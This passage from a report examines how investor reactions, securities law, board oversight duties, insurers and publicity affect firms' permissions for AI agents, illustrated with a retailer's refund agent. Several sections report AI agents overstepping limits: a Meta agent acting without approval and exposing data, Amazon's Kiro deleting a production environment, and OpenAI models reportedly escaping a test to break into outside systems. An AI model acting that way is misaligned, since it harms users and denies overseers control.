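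*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) reports a much more alarming average abnormal loss of 21.04% from AI incidents at five US banks and financial firms. If losses of that size were typical, banks would have good reason to keep agents away from customers.

But an average of five can depend almost entirely on one company. If four of the firms had each lost 1.3%, the same as in an ordinary data breach, and the fifth had lost everything, the average loss would be exactly 21.04%. This example is hypothetical, but it shows that the average can be a poor guide to a typical case. The five firms also had higher bankruptcy risk and weaker cash flow than firms without incidents. The incidents may have caused that weakness, or the firms may already have been in trouble, which would make their shares more volatile regardless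 of what their AI did. The study's other result, a three-day fall of 0.13% across the financial industry, suggests that investors didn't draw large conclusions about other firms' AI.

#### The release of ChatGPT

In *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, Ceccarelli and Wang (2026) asked whether investors penalize companies that seem likely to have AI incidents, before any occur. They treated the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as the point when investors became more aware of the benefits and dangers of AI. They judged how well each company managed its risks by its ESG score, a rating of its environmental, social and governance record. They excluded technology companies, so the results concern companies that mostly use AI rather than build it.

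In their model, the chance of a serious AI failure is

*p* = *p*₀ + *η* × *z* × (1 − *s*)²

where *p*₀ is the chance of a bad event without AI, *z* is how much AI the company uses, *s* is how well it manages social risks (from 0 to 1), and *η* sets how strongly AI use adds to the danger. Because of the square, improvements matter most at badly managed companies. Raising *s* from 0.2 to 0.4 cuts the last factor by 0.28, but raising it from 0.8 to 1 cuts it by only 0.04.

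Share prices followed this pattern. From the day before the release to ten trading days after it, companies in the bottom fifth for ESG had an average abnormal return of -2.9%, compared with about +1% for the top fifth. The gap was widest among companies heavily exposed to AI, and the part of the ESG score most strongly linked to returns was how companies handled privacy and data security. Changes in analysts' earnings forecasts did not differ between the two groups, but insuring against a crash in the low-rated shares became more expensive. Ceccarelli and Wang conclude that investors had become more worried about rare disasters at these companies.

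This is the best evidence that markets can penalize careless use of AI before anything goes wrong. But most of it comes from one date, when the chairman of the Federal Reserve also signaled smaller increases in interest rates, which sent US shares up sharply. Ceccarelli and Wang adjusted for how closely each company's shares track the market, and interest rates alone don't easily explain the link with AI exposure. They also found a similar pattern in November 2023, when OpenAI's board briefly removed Sam Altman as chief executive, but that is still only two events.

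After the initial fall, an investor who bought the badly rated AI-exposed companies and bet against the well-rated ones would have made about 55% between January 2023 and December 2024. Ceccarelli and Wang see this as the reward investors demanded for holding risky shares, but that fall might also have been an overreaction that later corrected itself. Either way, the badly rated companies' shares did very well over those two years, which matters to a manager deciding how careful to be.

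In *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, Shen (2026) sorted 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025 by the kind of AI risk they described. Shen then tested whether shares that move with each kind of news earn higher returns, as they should if investors demand compensation for that risk. Exposure to news about privacy and security, criminal misuse, and economic or environmental harm had no reliable effect on returns. Exposure to news about misinformation did, but the peaks in that category mostly coincided with events such as the passage of the EU's AI Act. Shen thinks investors were responding to how clear AI policy was rather than to false information.

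Finance theory suggests that results will be weak for agent failures in particular. An investor who owns a small piece of 500 companies hardly notices when one company's agent wipes a database, and so has no reason to demand a higher return for that risk. The company's shares can still fall when it happens.

### Publicity without a large direct loss

The most famous case of a company paying for what its AI told a customer involves Air Canada's chatbot. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about discounts for people traveling after a death in the family, and it told him he could apply after his trip. The airline's policy did not allow this. According to *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), Moffatt paid full fare, and Air Canada admitted that the chatbot had misled him but refused him a refund. The airline argued before a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was a separate legal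 entity responsible for its own actions.

In February 2024 the tribunal rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees, which is slightly more than Air Canada's revenue per second. News organizations around the world covered the ruling, largely because the airline's defense was odd, and lawyers still cite it as a warning that a company is responsible for what its chatbot says.

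Air Canada's revenue shows no sign that customers left after the ruling. It rose by about 2% in 2024, to C$22.3 billion. Some people may have chosen another airline out of annoyance, but too few to noticeably affect a total that large. An event study would not help much, because Air Canada published its annual results two days after the ruling, and any movement in its share price could be a response to those results.

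On 14 August 2025, Reuters reported that an internal Meta document had allowed the company's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages. A US senator opened an investigation the next day, and 44 state attorneys general sent a warning letter to Meta and other AI companies later that month.

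Meta had lost no money directly, so any immediate loss would have come from publicity. Its shares barely moved on the day of the story. They slipped over the following week, but so did those of other large technology companies. In September, an average of 3.54 billion people used at least one of Meta's apps each day, 8% more than a year earlier, and the company's revenue for the quarter was up 26%. On 30 October, its shares fell 11% after it reported a large tax charge and told investors that its spending on AI would grow even faster. This suggests that investors cared much more about Meta's AI spending than about its chatbots' treatment of children.

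Neither case is a perfect test, because leaving Facebook means leaving one's friends there, and Air Canada has little competition on some routes. A retailer whose customers can buy the same products elsewhere has more to fear. The Meta scandal also led to investigations that could cost the company money years later, as Facebook's $5 billion fine did after Cambridge Analytica.

In February 2023, a promotional video for Bard, Google's first competitor to ChatGPT, showed the chatbot wrongly crediting the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* reports that after the error, Alphabet's shares fell by as much as 9% in a day and the company lost about $100 billion in market value.

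Bard's wrong answer about telescopes caused no direct loss, because nobody had relied on it. The $100 billion fall in market value probably reflected a larger worry that Google was losing the race to replace the search engine that earned most of its money. Microsoft had announced a version of Bing built on OpenAI's technology the day before. Google promised more testing by outsiders and carried on with Bard, and its shares were back above their earlier level within about three months. An executive might reasonably conclude that a company should check its demonstration videos and catch up with competitors as soon as possible.

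### Investors' appetite for AI

Investors don't reliably reward companies for announcing AI projects, so companies can't count on a higher share price as an incentive to deploy agents. Keil, Martin and Schiereck (2026), in *Do Investors Trust in AI Investments of European Companies?*, studied 526 AI announcements by large European companies between 2015 and 2024. On average, the shares fell by 0.176% over three days, a small but statistically significant loss. A company worth $10 billion would lose about $18 million in market value.

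The reaction was less negative when the company named a specific AI technology, worked with AI specialists or made the announcement after ChatGPT's release. Mentioning rules such as the AI Act made no significant difference. *The Effect of AI Investment Announcements on Adopting Companies Abnormal Returns*, by Kurter and Bhatti, found only a marginal effect from 138 announcements by 53 of Britain's largest listed companies between 2019 and 2023.

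A press release about AI does little for the share price on the day, partly because investors may already have expected the investment, and partly because they can see the cost immediately but the benefit has yet to arrive. Over longer periods, AI seems to help companies more. Earlier studies that Ceccarelli and Wang review found that companies investing in AI grew faster, and that companies whose work generative AI could do outperformed others after ChatGPT's release. Fast-growing companies may have more money to invest in AI, so these studies can't show that AI caused all of the difference.

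Investors may also react to how a company describes its AI plans, and a company can change that description without changing what its agents do. *Exploring the relationship between human-centric AI and firm idiosyncratic risks* (2026) argues from contrasting cases that investors prefer strategies framed around helping people to those framed around replacing workers.

Fear of falling behind is the stronger pressure. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) studies how investors reprice companies when an AI developer shows that its agents can do something new, such as rewrite old software. On 23 February 2026, IBM's shares fell by about 13% after Anthropic described how its coding agent could modernize programs written in COBOL, a decades-old programming language. No agent at IBM had failed, but the company earns money from the mainframe computers on which much of that software runs. The fall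 was ten times the average loss from a data breach, though this compares one dramatic day with an average over many companies, and most announcements of new AI abilities don't cause a fall nearly that large.

Executives seem to feel pressure from the market's enthusiasm for AI. In a 2025 IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives, 64% said the risk of falling behind had led them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood the value. In another 2025 survey, for the software company Dataiku, 74% of about 500 chief executives thought they could lose their job within two years if they didn't deliver measurable gains from AI. Both companies sell AI products and benefit when hesitation looks dangerous, so the exact percentages deserve little trust. But chief executives probably do respond to the market's enthusiasm. *Feedback on Emerging Corporate Policies* cites a growing body of research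 in which managers use share prices for guidance, and it treats AI adoption as a decision for which they have few better sources.

### AI washing

A company can seek credit for AI it hasn't built by making false or inflated statements to investors, a practice called AI washing. This is the one area where securities law has dealt with AI directly and repeatedly. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe repeated SEC warnings about the accuracy of AI disclosures, backed by enforcement and lawsuits.

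The SEC brought its first such cases in March 2024 against two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, which paid a total of $400,000 to settle. Delphia had falsely told clients that its AI used their personal data to choose investments. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of Nate, a privately held shopping app company. They alleged that he had raised more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases, when contract workers in the Philippines and elsewhere were completing them by hand.

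Presto Automation's case is the closest to a public company's use of agents. Presto sold restaurants a voice system that took drive-through orders, and it told investors that the system eliminated the need for human order-taking. The SEC found that the vast majority of orders still needed human help. Presto settled in January 2025 without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC imposed no penalty, partly because Presto had cooperated and was short of money.

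If Presto had told investors that employees helped with most of its orders, the SEC would have had no complaint about that claim, and Presto could have kept the same system in the same restaurants. Those employees made the system safer by catching mistakes. A company that took the wrong lesson from the case might remove such employees so that it could truthfully claim its AI works without them.

#### Shareholder suits

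Private investors sue over AI claims more often than the SEC does. Cornerstone Research and Stanford Law School counted seven AI-related securities class actions in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 12 in the first half of 2025, about a tenth of all new cases in that half-year. Oxford Law Blogs (2024) links the rise to investors' growing skepticism about what companies say about their AI. In *AI Legal Risk Disclosure, SEC Scrutiny, and Legal Proceedings*, Morrison describes a more recent review of company filings, which found companies reporting lawsuits over AI capabilities, AI products and statements about AI. Morrison also notes that the SEC has made AI one of its focus areas for 2026 examinations.

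In June 2025, three months after Apple delayed a more capable, AI-based version of Siri, shareholders sued the company, alleging that it had misled them about how soon the new version would be ready. The complaint was about Apple's promise, not any harm Siri had done. Apple could have avoided it by promising less or by releasing the features on time, but rushing the release would have been more dangerous for users than promising less.

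These suits give companies a good reason to have a lawyer check what they say about their agents. Sometimes that check will also improve the agent. If the retailer wants to write that its agent gets 99% of refunds right, somebody has to measure the error rate and may find a problem worth fixing. But a lawyer who can't verify the number can delete it without anyone changing the agent.

Shareholders also need a loss before they can sue. The D&O Diary notes that they have struggled to prove one after cyber incidents when the share price fell only briefly, and suggests that the ISS figures could help them show lasting damage. Boasts about AI are easier to attack, because a company's share price can fall further when it has raised investors' hopes and then disappoints them. The law therefore puts more pressure on companies that exaggerate what their agents can do than on companies whose agents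 make mistakes.

### Which way the pressure points

A rough calculation compares the expected loss from an agent's failure with the savings from using it. Suppose a company is worth $10 billion and a public failure by one of its agents would cut its value by 1.3%, the average for a data breach, or $130 million. If the company thinks there is a 5% chance of such a failure each year, the expected cost is $6.5 million a year. Any agent that saves more than that each year is worth keeping, even if the company considers only its shareholders and does nothing to make the agent safer.

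Most failures should cost less, since investors seem to care less about errors that don't leak data, and many errors never become public. The cost could be much higher for a small company. At a company worth $500 million, Block's figure of about 7.5% would mean a loss of $37.5 million, which is nearly six times as large relative to the company's value and gives a manager there more reason to be careful.

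For large companies, investors and customers probably push toward using more agents. On average they punish careless failures lightly, but they can severely punish a company that seems to be falling behind on AI. The direction is fairly clear, but nobody has measured both pressures in the same companies over the same period. The comparison also relies on data breaches, which may be a poor guide to how investors would react if an agent lost a bank's money in an afternoon.

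The average penalty also doesn't show how bad the worst cases can be. General Motors closed its driverless taxi business, Cruise, after an accident and Cruise's handling of it. A company that fears the same outcome might restrict an agent even if the average penalty is small. The calculation also leaves out managers' own incentives, which may differ from shareholders'.

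## How outside pressure reaches the decision to deploy an agent

Shareholders bear most of the loss when an agent's failure lowers the share price, but a manager several levels below the board usually decides what the agent may do. Outside pressure changes that decision only if somebody passes it down to the manager. US law places strict duties on the chief executive and chief financial officer but almost none on the manager. The executives rely on lawyers and security staff to tell them what has gone wrong, and those staff may then ask the manager to restrict the agent.

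### What executives certify

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, whose leaders said they had not known about them. The chief executive and chief financial officer must now certify each annual and quarterly report. They state that, as far as they know, the report contains no material misstatement, and that they have evaluated the company's disclosure controls, the procedures that get information to the people who decide what to disclose in time for them to act on it. These controls cover security problems as well as accounts. An executive who willfully certifies a report knowing that it breaks the rules faces up to 20 years in prison.

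A company can break the rule on disclosure controls without lying. In May 2019 a journalist told First American, a title insurance company, that its website was exposing more than 800 million images of documents, some with Social Security numbers. The executives issued a statement and filed a Form 8-K without knowing that the company's security staff had found the flaw months earlier and failed to fix it on schedule. In 2021 First American paid about $488,000 to settle SEC charges over its disclosure controls, without admitting or denying the findings.

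The duty to maintain disclosure controls has limits. In the SolarWinds case, the judge dismissed a claim about those controls because the company had a system for rating and escalating security incidents. Staff had underrated some incidents, but the judge held that mistakes in using a system don't prove that the system is defective.

The law therefore requires the retailer to have a reliable way to inform the people who write its filings of a serious agent failure. The retailer chooses the details. It might tell staff to report any agent error that costs more than $100,000 or exposes personal data, but no securities rule sets those criteria. In 2002 the SEC recommended, but didn't require, that companies form a committee to decide on disclosure, and many did.

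The public may not hear of a failure even when staff escalate it. In March 2026 an AI agent at Meta acted without approval, and sensitive company and user data became visible to employees who had no right to see it. Mann's *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert* drew on an internal incident report, so someone had evidently escalated the failure. Meta said that no user data had been mishandled. Its disclosure controls may have worked as the law intends, with managers hearing about the incident and judging it immaterial.

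### From incident reports to permissions

A lawyer who must decide quickly whether an agent's leak is material needs to know what the agent did and whom to ask about it, which is a reason to keep logs and name an owner for every agent. The case for narrow permissions and human approval is less direct, because they mainly make incidents less likely rather than help the company report them.

| Control | What US securities law requires | What the company decides |
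|---|---|---|
| Logs | Accurate records of the company's transactions | Whether to record everything else the agent reads, changes and sends |
| Named owner | Nothing specific to agents | Whether one person answers for each agent |
| Narrow permissions | Reasonable assurance that access to assets follows management's authorization | What the agent can see and change |
| Human approval | Reasonable assurance that transactions follow management's "general or specific" authorization | Whether a person checks every action, only large ones, or none |

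The word "general" in the last row is broad enough that the retailer's management can approve a refund policy and let the agent apply it 2,000 times a day without anyone reviewing the individual payments.

The law puts more pressure on companies when their agents handle the accounts. Public companies must assess their controls over financial reporting every year, and at larger companies an outside auditor must give an opinion on those controls. An auditor will probably ask who can override an agent that posts invoices to the ledger, but has little reason to ask about one that only answers customers' questions.

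In 2018 the SEC reported on nine companies whose employees had sent criminals a total of nearly $100 million after receiving fake emails that seemed to come from executives or suppliers. The SEC charged none of the companies, but warned companies to consider such fraud when designing their accounting controls. A prompt injection that makes an agent pay a false invoice is a similar fraud, so the warning gives finance departments a good reason to have a person approve unusual payments.

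Some companies have adopted these controls without having had a public failure. ServiceNow, a listed software company, found in an internal test in 2025 that its security staff could prompt an agent built for routine personnel requests to change employees' salaries. According to *ServiceNow Limits AI Agent Access After Salary Glitch* (Cross, 2026), the agent wasn't supposed to use the function that changed pay, but nothing stopped it. The controls Cross describes include an inventory of what each agent can change, a named owner, human approval for high-risk actions and a way to shut an agent down quickly.

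ServiceNow learned its lesson from a test that investors knew nothing about, although a securities lawyer might have written the same list. Security teams have long given employees only the access their jobs require, so they would probably want the same limits for agents even if the SEC didn't exist. ServiceNow also sells software for controlling agents, so it has a reason to talk about the danger.

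The bank BNY has deployed 100 "digital employees" that have their own logins and report to a human manager, according to American Banker's *How banks are laying the foundation for agentic AI*. Separate logins let investigators distinguish an agent's actions from its manager's.

### The duty of oversight in Delaware

Directors can also face lawsuits for failing to supervise the company. Most large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts set out this duty in the 1996 *Caremark* case. Pierluigi Matera writes on Columbia Law School's corporate law blog that directors can be liable if they failed to set up any system for reporting problems to the board, or if they had one but consciously ignored its reports.

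For years these claims almost always failed. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), however, the Delaware Supreme Court let shareholders proceed with a claim over a listeria outbreak that killed three people and was caused by ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries. The company's board had no committee on food safety and no regular process for discussing it. The court held that failing to monitor a compliance issue "intrinsically critical" to the business supports an inference of bad faith, according to Richards, Layton & Finger's *Three Lessons From Three Years of Post-'Marchand' Caselaw* (2023). The same article reports that Delaware courts refused to dismiss four of the next nine cases.

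Food safety is critical to Blue Bell because the company sells only ice cream. An AI agent that handles refunds is much less critical to a large retailer. An online bank that lets agents move customers' money would be in a position closer to Blue Bell's, particularly if its board never discussed what those agents could do.

In 2023 the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's business court, held that officers, like directors, have a duty of oversight. They must watch for problems in their own area and report serious ones upward. McDonald's shareholders had alleged that the company's head of human resources, David Fairhurst, ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment and harassed employees himself. Five weeks later the court dismissed the claims against the directors, who had responded to the warnings. The claim against Fairhurst also ended, because the board could decide for itself whether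 the company should sue him. Akin Gump's *Delaware Court of Chancery Rules Workplace Sexual Misconduct Oversight Failures Can Support* (2026) reports that in early 2026 the same court let oversight claims over workplace sexual misconduct proceed against directors and senior officers at another company.

The ruling on officers probably matters more for agents than directors' duty does. A security chief who learned that agents were leaking customer records and told nobody could in principle be sued personally. That gives officers a reason to report such problems, though an officer could satisfy the duty by telling superiors who then did nothing.

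#### Why the claims rarely succeed

*Duty of Oversight* (2026) repeats a judge's remark that a *Caremark* claim is "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff. Shareholders must show that directors acted in bad faith, not just carelessly. Because they are suing on the company's behalf, they normally have to show first that the board can't fairly decide whether to bring the case itself. They must do this with specific facts, before they can question witnesses or demand most internal documents.

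Two suits against Boeing's directors show how much the board's records matter. The first followed two crashes of the 737 MAX and survived a motion to dismiss. It settled for $237 million, the largest settlement in a Delaware case of this kind, according to Cooley's *Delaware Chancery Reaffirms Challenges In Pleading a Caremark Case*. The second followed a January 2024 accident in which a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines jet in flight. The court dismissed that suit on 13 August 2026.

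This time, the board had received detailed reports on safety and manufacturing. The shareholders argued that these reports were warnings the directors had ignored. The judge accepted Boeing's reply that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is." In *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley (2026) stress that judges won't second-guess good-faith decisions about business risk. Their firm represents Boeing, but the reasoning is sensible, because directors would ask for less detailed reports if thorough ones could be used to prove disloyalty.

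A lawsuit against directors over an agent that leaked customer data would resemble the one against Marriott's directors, which followed the theft of data on hundreds of millions of hotel guests. In that case, *Firemen's Retirement System of St. Louis v. Arne M. Sorenson*, the Delaware Court of Chancery accepted that cybersecurity deserves the board's attention but dismissed the claims because the directors had not knowingly neglected it. As of May 2026, no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026).

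Directors may take precautions against lawsuits that they would almost certainly win. *Oversizing Caremark* (Shiman, 2025) examines every Delaware *Caremark* case and argues that the doctrine has changed how boards work even though courts rarely find anyone liable. Its analysis of court decisions supports the claim about liability better than the claim about boards. A few very large claims may keep directors afraid. In July 2025 an $8 billion claim by Meta shareholders went to trial, and the parties settled on the second day. It was perhaps the first *Caremark* claim involving a public company's director to reach trial.

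If fear of these suits does influence boards, it encourages them to ask for reports and keep good minutes. A board has a strong defense if it hears about the refund agent's errors every quarter, discusses them and decides to accept them. It doesn't legally need to take away the agent's access to payments.

#### Directors who know about AI

Few directors have the background to question such a report closely. The Conference Board reported in April 2026 that 2.7% of S&P 500 directors have disclosed AI expertise, or about 0.3 directors on a typical board of 11. Even if no board had more than one such director, about 70% of boards would have none. Many more directors, 51%, have disclosed technology expertise of some kind, up from 20% in 2021.

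Disclosed expertise is an imperfect measure, since a director can understand AI without the company mentioning it, and a company can exaggerate what a director knows. But some executives also doubt their board's knowledge of AI. In a Conference Board survey of 130 executives, mostly from US public companies, 23% called their board highly fluent in AI and 25% said it had little or no fluency. Only 21% planned to add directors with expertise in AI or technology. A board doesn't have to choose an agent's permissions, but directors who can't tell read access from write access will find it hard to notice when management has chosen badly.

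### Insurers

Insurance is a second way the cost of failure can reach a manager. An insurer can charge more to cover a risky agent, demand safeguards or refuse coverage. So far, the most visible change has been insurers gaining the option to refuse.

In January 2026 Verisk, whose ISO unit writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for general liability policies. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation, when these arise from generative AI. The second excludes only personal and advertising injury, and the third excludes injury and damage caused by a company's products or finished work. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes the definition of generative AI,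 which covers trained systems that can create "content or responses" and therefore clearly includes agents built on language models.

These exclusions would make little difference to the refund agent, because wrong refunds are neither an injury nor damage to physical property, and general liability policies already commonly exclude data breaches. The exclusions matter more for an agent that directs warehouse machinery, or one that writes to a customer's employer and falsely accuses the customer of fraud.

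Another insurer, Berkley, has introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for its liability policies for directors and officers, professional errors, and managers of benefit plans. It excludes almost any claim connected with using or developing AI, including claims about a company's AI policies. A director whose policy has this exclusion might not be covered if sued over poor oversight of agents. The company's cyber or property policies may still cover business interruption involving AI (Jones Day, 2026).

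Nobody seems to know how widely insurers use the exclusions. Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms at Verisk, told Insurance Journal in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, had seen more insurers asking state regulators for permission to use them. She expected rapid adoption but thought some insurers would charge extra for AI risks instead of excluding them. AI exclusions are "still rare" in directors' and officers' policies, according to Bundschuh and Fassbach, an insurance broker and a lawyer who studied the AI disclosures of 26 companies.

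If an insurer excludes an AI agent from coverage, the company must pay for the agent's failures itself, which should make it more careful. But the insurer then has no reason to inspect the agent. Insurers can have more influence when they keep covering a risk. Around 2021, for example, many began to require multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) before they would sell cyber insurance. Bundschuh and Fassbach report that insurers already use the detail in companies' AI disclosures to help set prices. This could reward companies that have better controls, or companies that describe ordinary controls well.

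### Failures that changed what agents may do

Amazon tightened access after a failure that reporters linked to an AI tool, though it disputes much of their reporting. In December 2025, a service that customers use to track their spending on Amazon's cloud went down for 13 hours. According to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes, and the tool chose to "delete and recreate the environment". An earlier Financial Times story, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, reported that AI tools had the same permissions as the people operating them. The engineers involved normally would have needed a second person's approval, but in this case they did not.

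Amazon blamed "misconfigured access controls" and said the same thing could have happened with any tool. The disruption affected one service in one of its 39 cloud regions, and no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorization by default, but the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected. Amazon and its critics disagree about what to blame, but in both accounts the tool had too much access. Amazon addressed this by making peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems that customers use, but it didn't say whether a person must review each change an agent makes.

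The argument resumed in March 2026, after Amazon's shopping site went down for nearly six hours. The Financial Times saw a briefing note that described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. The newspaper reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes.

*'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that Amazon denied any such requirement. In its own statement, Amazon called reports of new approval rules for engineers using AI tools "false". It said that none of the incidents involved code written by AI and that only one involved an AI tool, when an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also said that the Financial Times had corrected parts of its first report.

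The sign-off rule would be the clearest example of a company restricting AI after a failure, but it remains in dispute. Disclosure probably had little to do with the peer review rule, which is undisputed, because a fault in a cost-tracking service is far too small to be material to Amazon. The company also described its safeguards as already in place when it answered the first press report. Publicity more visibly affected how Amazon described the incidents, which it insisted were not the AI's fault. Amazon was also pushing its engineers to use AI more, with a target for 80% of developers to use AI coding tools every week.

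In a second case, Meta switched off its AI support assistant after hackers used it to take over Instagram accounts. The assistant had been sending password reset links to email addresses without checking that they belonged to the account holders. The attacks affected up to 20,225 accounts and lasted from 17 April to 31 May 2026, when Meta discovered them, according to The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts* (2026). Meta's quarterly report of 30 April didn't mention the attacks because the company hadn't yet discovered them. Meta planned to fix the flaw before turning the assistant back on, and to audit similar systems on its other platforms.

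Meta would have had to stop an attack like this even without public scrutiny. State data-breach notification laws, not SEC rules, led to a public account of it. In its *Notice of security incident* (2026), which does not mention AI, Meta told users about "a bug in our account recovery system" and said it had turned off "the tool the unauthorized party used".

Some US banks have restricted agents because of failures at other companies. Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026) reports that several large and mid-sized banks acted after OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into systems at Hugging Face and elsewhere. The banks are separating agents from critical systems, giving them fewer credentials, limiting how long they can run and blocking their access to passwords. One source said the incident had also made banks more reluctant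 to adopt the latest models.

This is better evidence that publicity can change permissions, because the banks had not suffered the failure themselves. But the report relies on anonymous sources, and bank managers may simply have learned that agents were more dangerous than they had thought. Bank supervisors had also been asking about guardrails, human oversight and "kill switches" months earlier, according to The Daily Record (2026). Most companies outside finance have no supervisor who asks such questions. Even among banks, most appear to lack kill switches and failure reporting, according to American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*.

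### When publicity changes the choice

Suppose the retailer is choosing between two versions of its refund agent. One has full write access and pays refunds and emails customers by itself. The other prepares each refund and email for an employee to approve.

With full access, wrong refunds cost the retailer the same $584,000 a year as before. If an employee takes one minute to approve each of the 730,000 refunds and labor costs $30 an hour, approvals cost $365,000 a year. If employees catch half of the errors, they save $292,000. Full access is therefore $73,000 a year cheaper than requiring approvals, counting only labor and direct losses.

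The agent could also cause a scandal, for example if an outsider tricked it into emailing customer records to strangers. If a scandal would cost the retailer $20 million in legal fees, settlements and lost business, and the chance of one each year is 2% with full access and 1% with approval, then approval saves another $200,000 a year on average (1% of $20 million). That makes approval the cheaper option by $127,000.

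The result changes if the approvals take longer or catch more errors:

| Time per approval, and errors caught | Cheaper option on labor and direct loss | Cheaper option with publicity and legal costs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute, half caught | Full access, by $73,000 | Approval, by $127,000 |
| 3 minutes, half caught | Full access, by $803,000 | Full access, by $603,000 |
| 1 minute, 80% caught | Approval, by $102,200 | Approval, by $302,200 |

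Publicity and legal costs change the decision only in the first row. In the second, checking is so expensive that the retailer accepts the risk even with those costs. In the third, approval covers its own cost by preventing wrong refunds, even without counting publicity and legal costs.

In the second row, the choice also depends on whose losses the manager counts. Requiring approval would be cheaper if a scandal cost more than $80.3 million. The retailer expects to lose only $20 million directly, but a 1.3% fall in the share price, the average after a data breach, would cost the shareholders of a $10 billion company $130 million. The manager would therefore require approval if they counted shareholders' losses, but not if they considered only the department's budget.

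The assumption that employees catch half of the errors may be too optimistic. Somebody who approves a refund every minute all day will probably start clicking without reading, and the retailer would then be paying for approvals that prevent very few errors.

Some restrictions cost much less than approval. Suppose the retailer could stop the agent from opening more than one customer's record at a time, at a cost of $15,000 a year, and that this would cut the annual chance of a large leak by half a percentage point. The restriction wouldn't prevent wrong refunds, and most of the direct harm from a leak would fall on customers, so direct losses alone give the retailer almost no reason to pay for it. If the retailer also counts the $20 million cost of a scandal, the restriction reduces its expected losses by $100,000 a year, far more than the restriction costs.

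## Company bans, restrictions and unapproved employee use

The retailer can limit what its refund agent does because it set the agent up. It has less control over an employee who connects a personal agent to a work email account without telling anyone. Since early 2023, companies have banned or restricted unapproved AI tools, first chatbots and then agents. These restrictions show that companies will sometimes give up a useful tool to avoid a risk. But the companies mostly cited concerns about confidential data, and many employees ignore the rules.

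### The bans of 2023

Samsung's chip division banned ChatGPT, then lifted the ban in early 2023. Three engineers soon put confidential information into it. According to *From human-centered to social-centered artificial intelligence* (2023), one shared source code from a semiconductor database, another asked for help with code that finds equipment defects, and a third had ChatGPT write the minutes of an internal meeting.

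Samsung's next ban, around the end of April, covered a different division, Device eXperience, which makes phones and home appliances (Kim, 2023, *Spooked by data leak, Samsung bans use of ChatGPT, other AI tools*). Samsung told staff in a memo that data sent to AI tools such as ChatGPT is stored on outside servers, where it is hard to retrieve or delete, and that other users might see it. In an internal survey, 65% of respondents had called the tools a security risk, according to The Japan Times (2023).

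The Washington Times (2023) described Samsung's restriction on AI chatbots as temporary. Jo (2023), in *Samsung bans AI chatbots after leak*, reported that the company was already building its own tools to translate, summarize documents and develop software. In November 2023 Samsung announced Gauss, a family of generative models that its employees were already using. Switching to Gauss mainly gave Samsung control over where its data went, since Gauss can make embarrassing mistakes just as ChatGPT can. Korean media had covered the leak in March, so embarrassment may have contributed to the ban.

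Other large companies also limited employees' use of ChatGPT in the same months. Fortune (2023) reported that Apple had restricted it over fears of data leaks, that Amazon had warned employees in January against uploading confidential information, and that JPMorgan and Bank of America had reportedly banned it. Amazon had at first told workers they could use ChatGPT carefully, but a company lawyer then warned them not to share code with it, reportedly after Amazon saw it reproduce internal data in its answers. Apple and Amazon also had a competitive reason for caution, since the data would have gone to OpenAI, whose main backer was Microsoft.

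Regulation probably mattered more at the banks. Press reports at the time attributed JPMorgan's restriction to its usual controls on outside software, not to a particular incident. US securities firms must keep records of employees' business messages, and in December 2021 JPMorgan's securities business agreed to pay $200 million because employees had discussed business on WhatsApp and other unapproved channels. Bank of America settled a similar case in 2022. Client business typed into ChatGPT would also have been missing from the bank's records. The duty to keep these records comes from securities law but is separate from the duty to inform investors.

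JPMorgan later built LLM Suite, an internal portal to other companies' language models, and by 2025 about 200,000 employees had access to it. Amazon had warned its engineers about an outside chatbot but later set targets for their use of AI coding tools.

Bans on chatbots also became rare in Denmark, which has the best data. In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations where chatbots are especially useful, such as software development, accounting and teaching. About 43% said their employer encouraged chatbots, 21% said it allowed them, and only 6% said it prohibited them. Bans were more common in jobs that involve sensitive data, such as financial advice, or where accuracy is critical, such as legal work.

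### Agents that employees install themselves

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people can run on their own computers. It became popular in January 2026 under its earlier name, Clawdbot. An agent on a work laptop may be able to reach everything the employee can, whereas a chatbot can leak only what an employee gives it.

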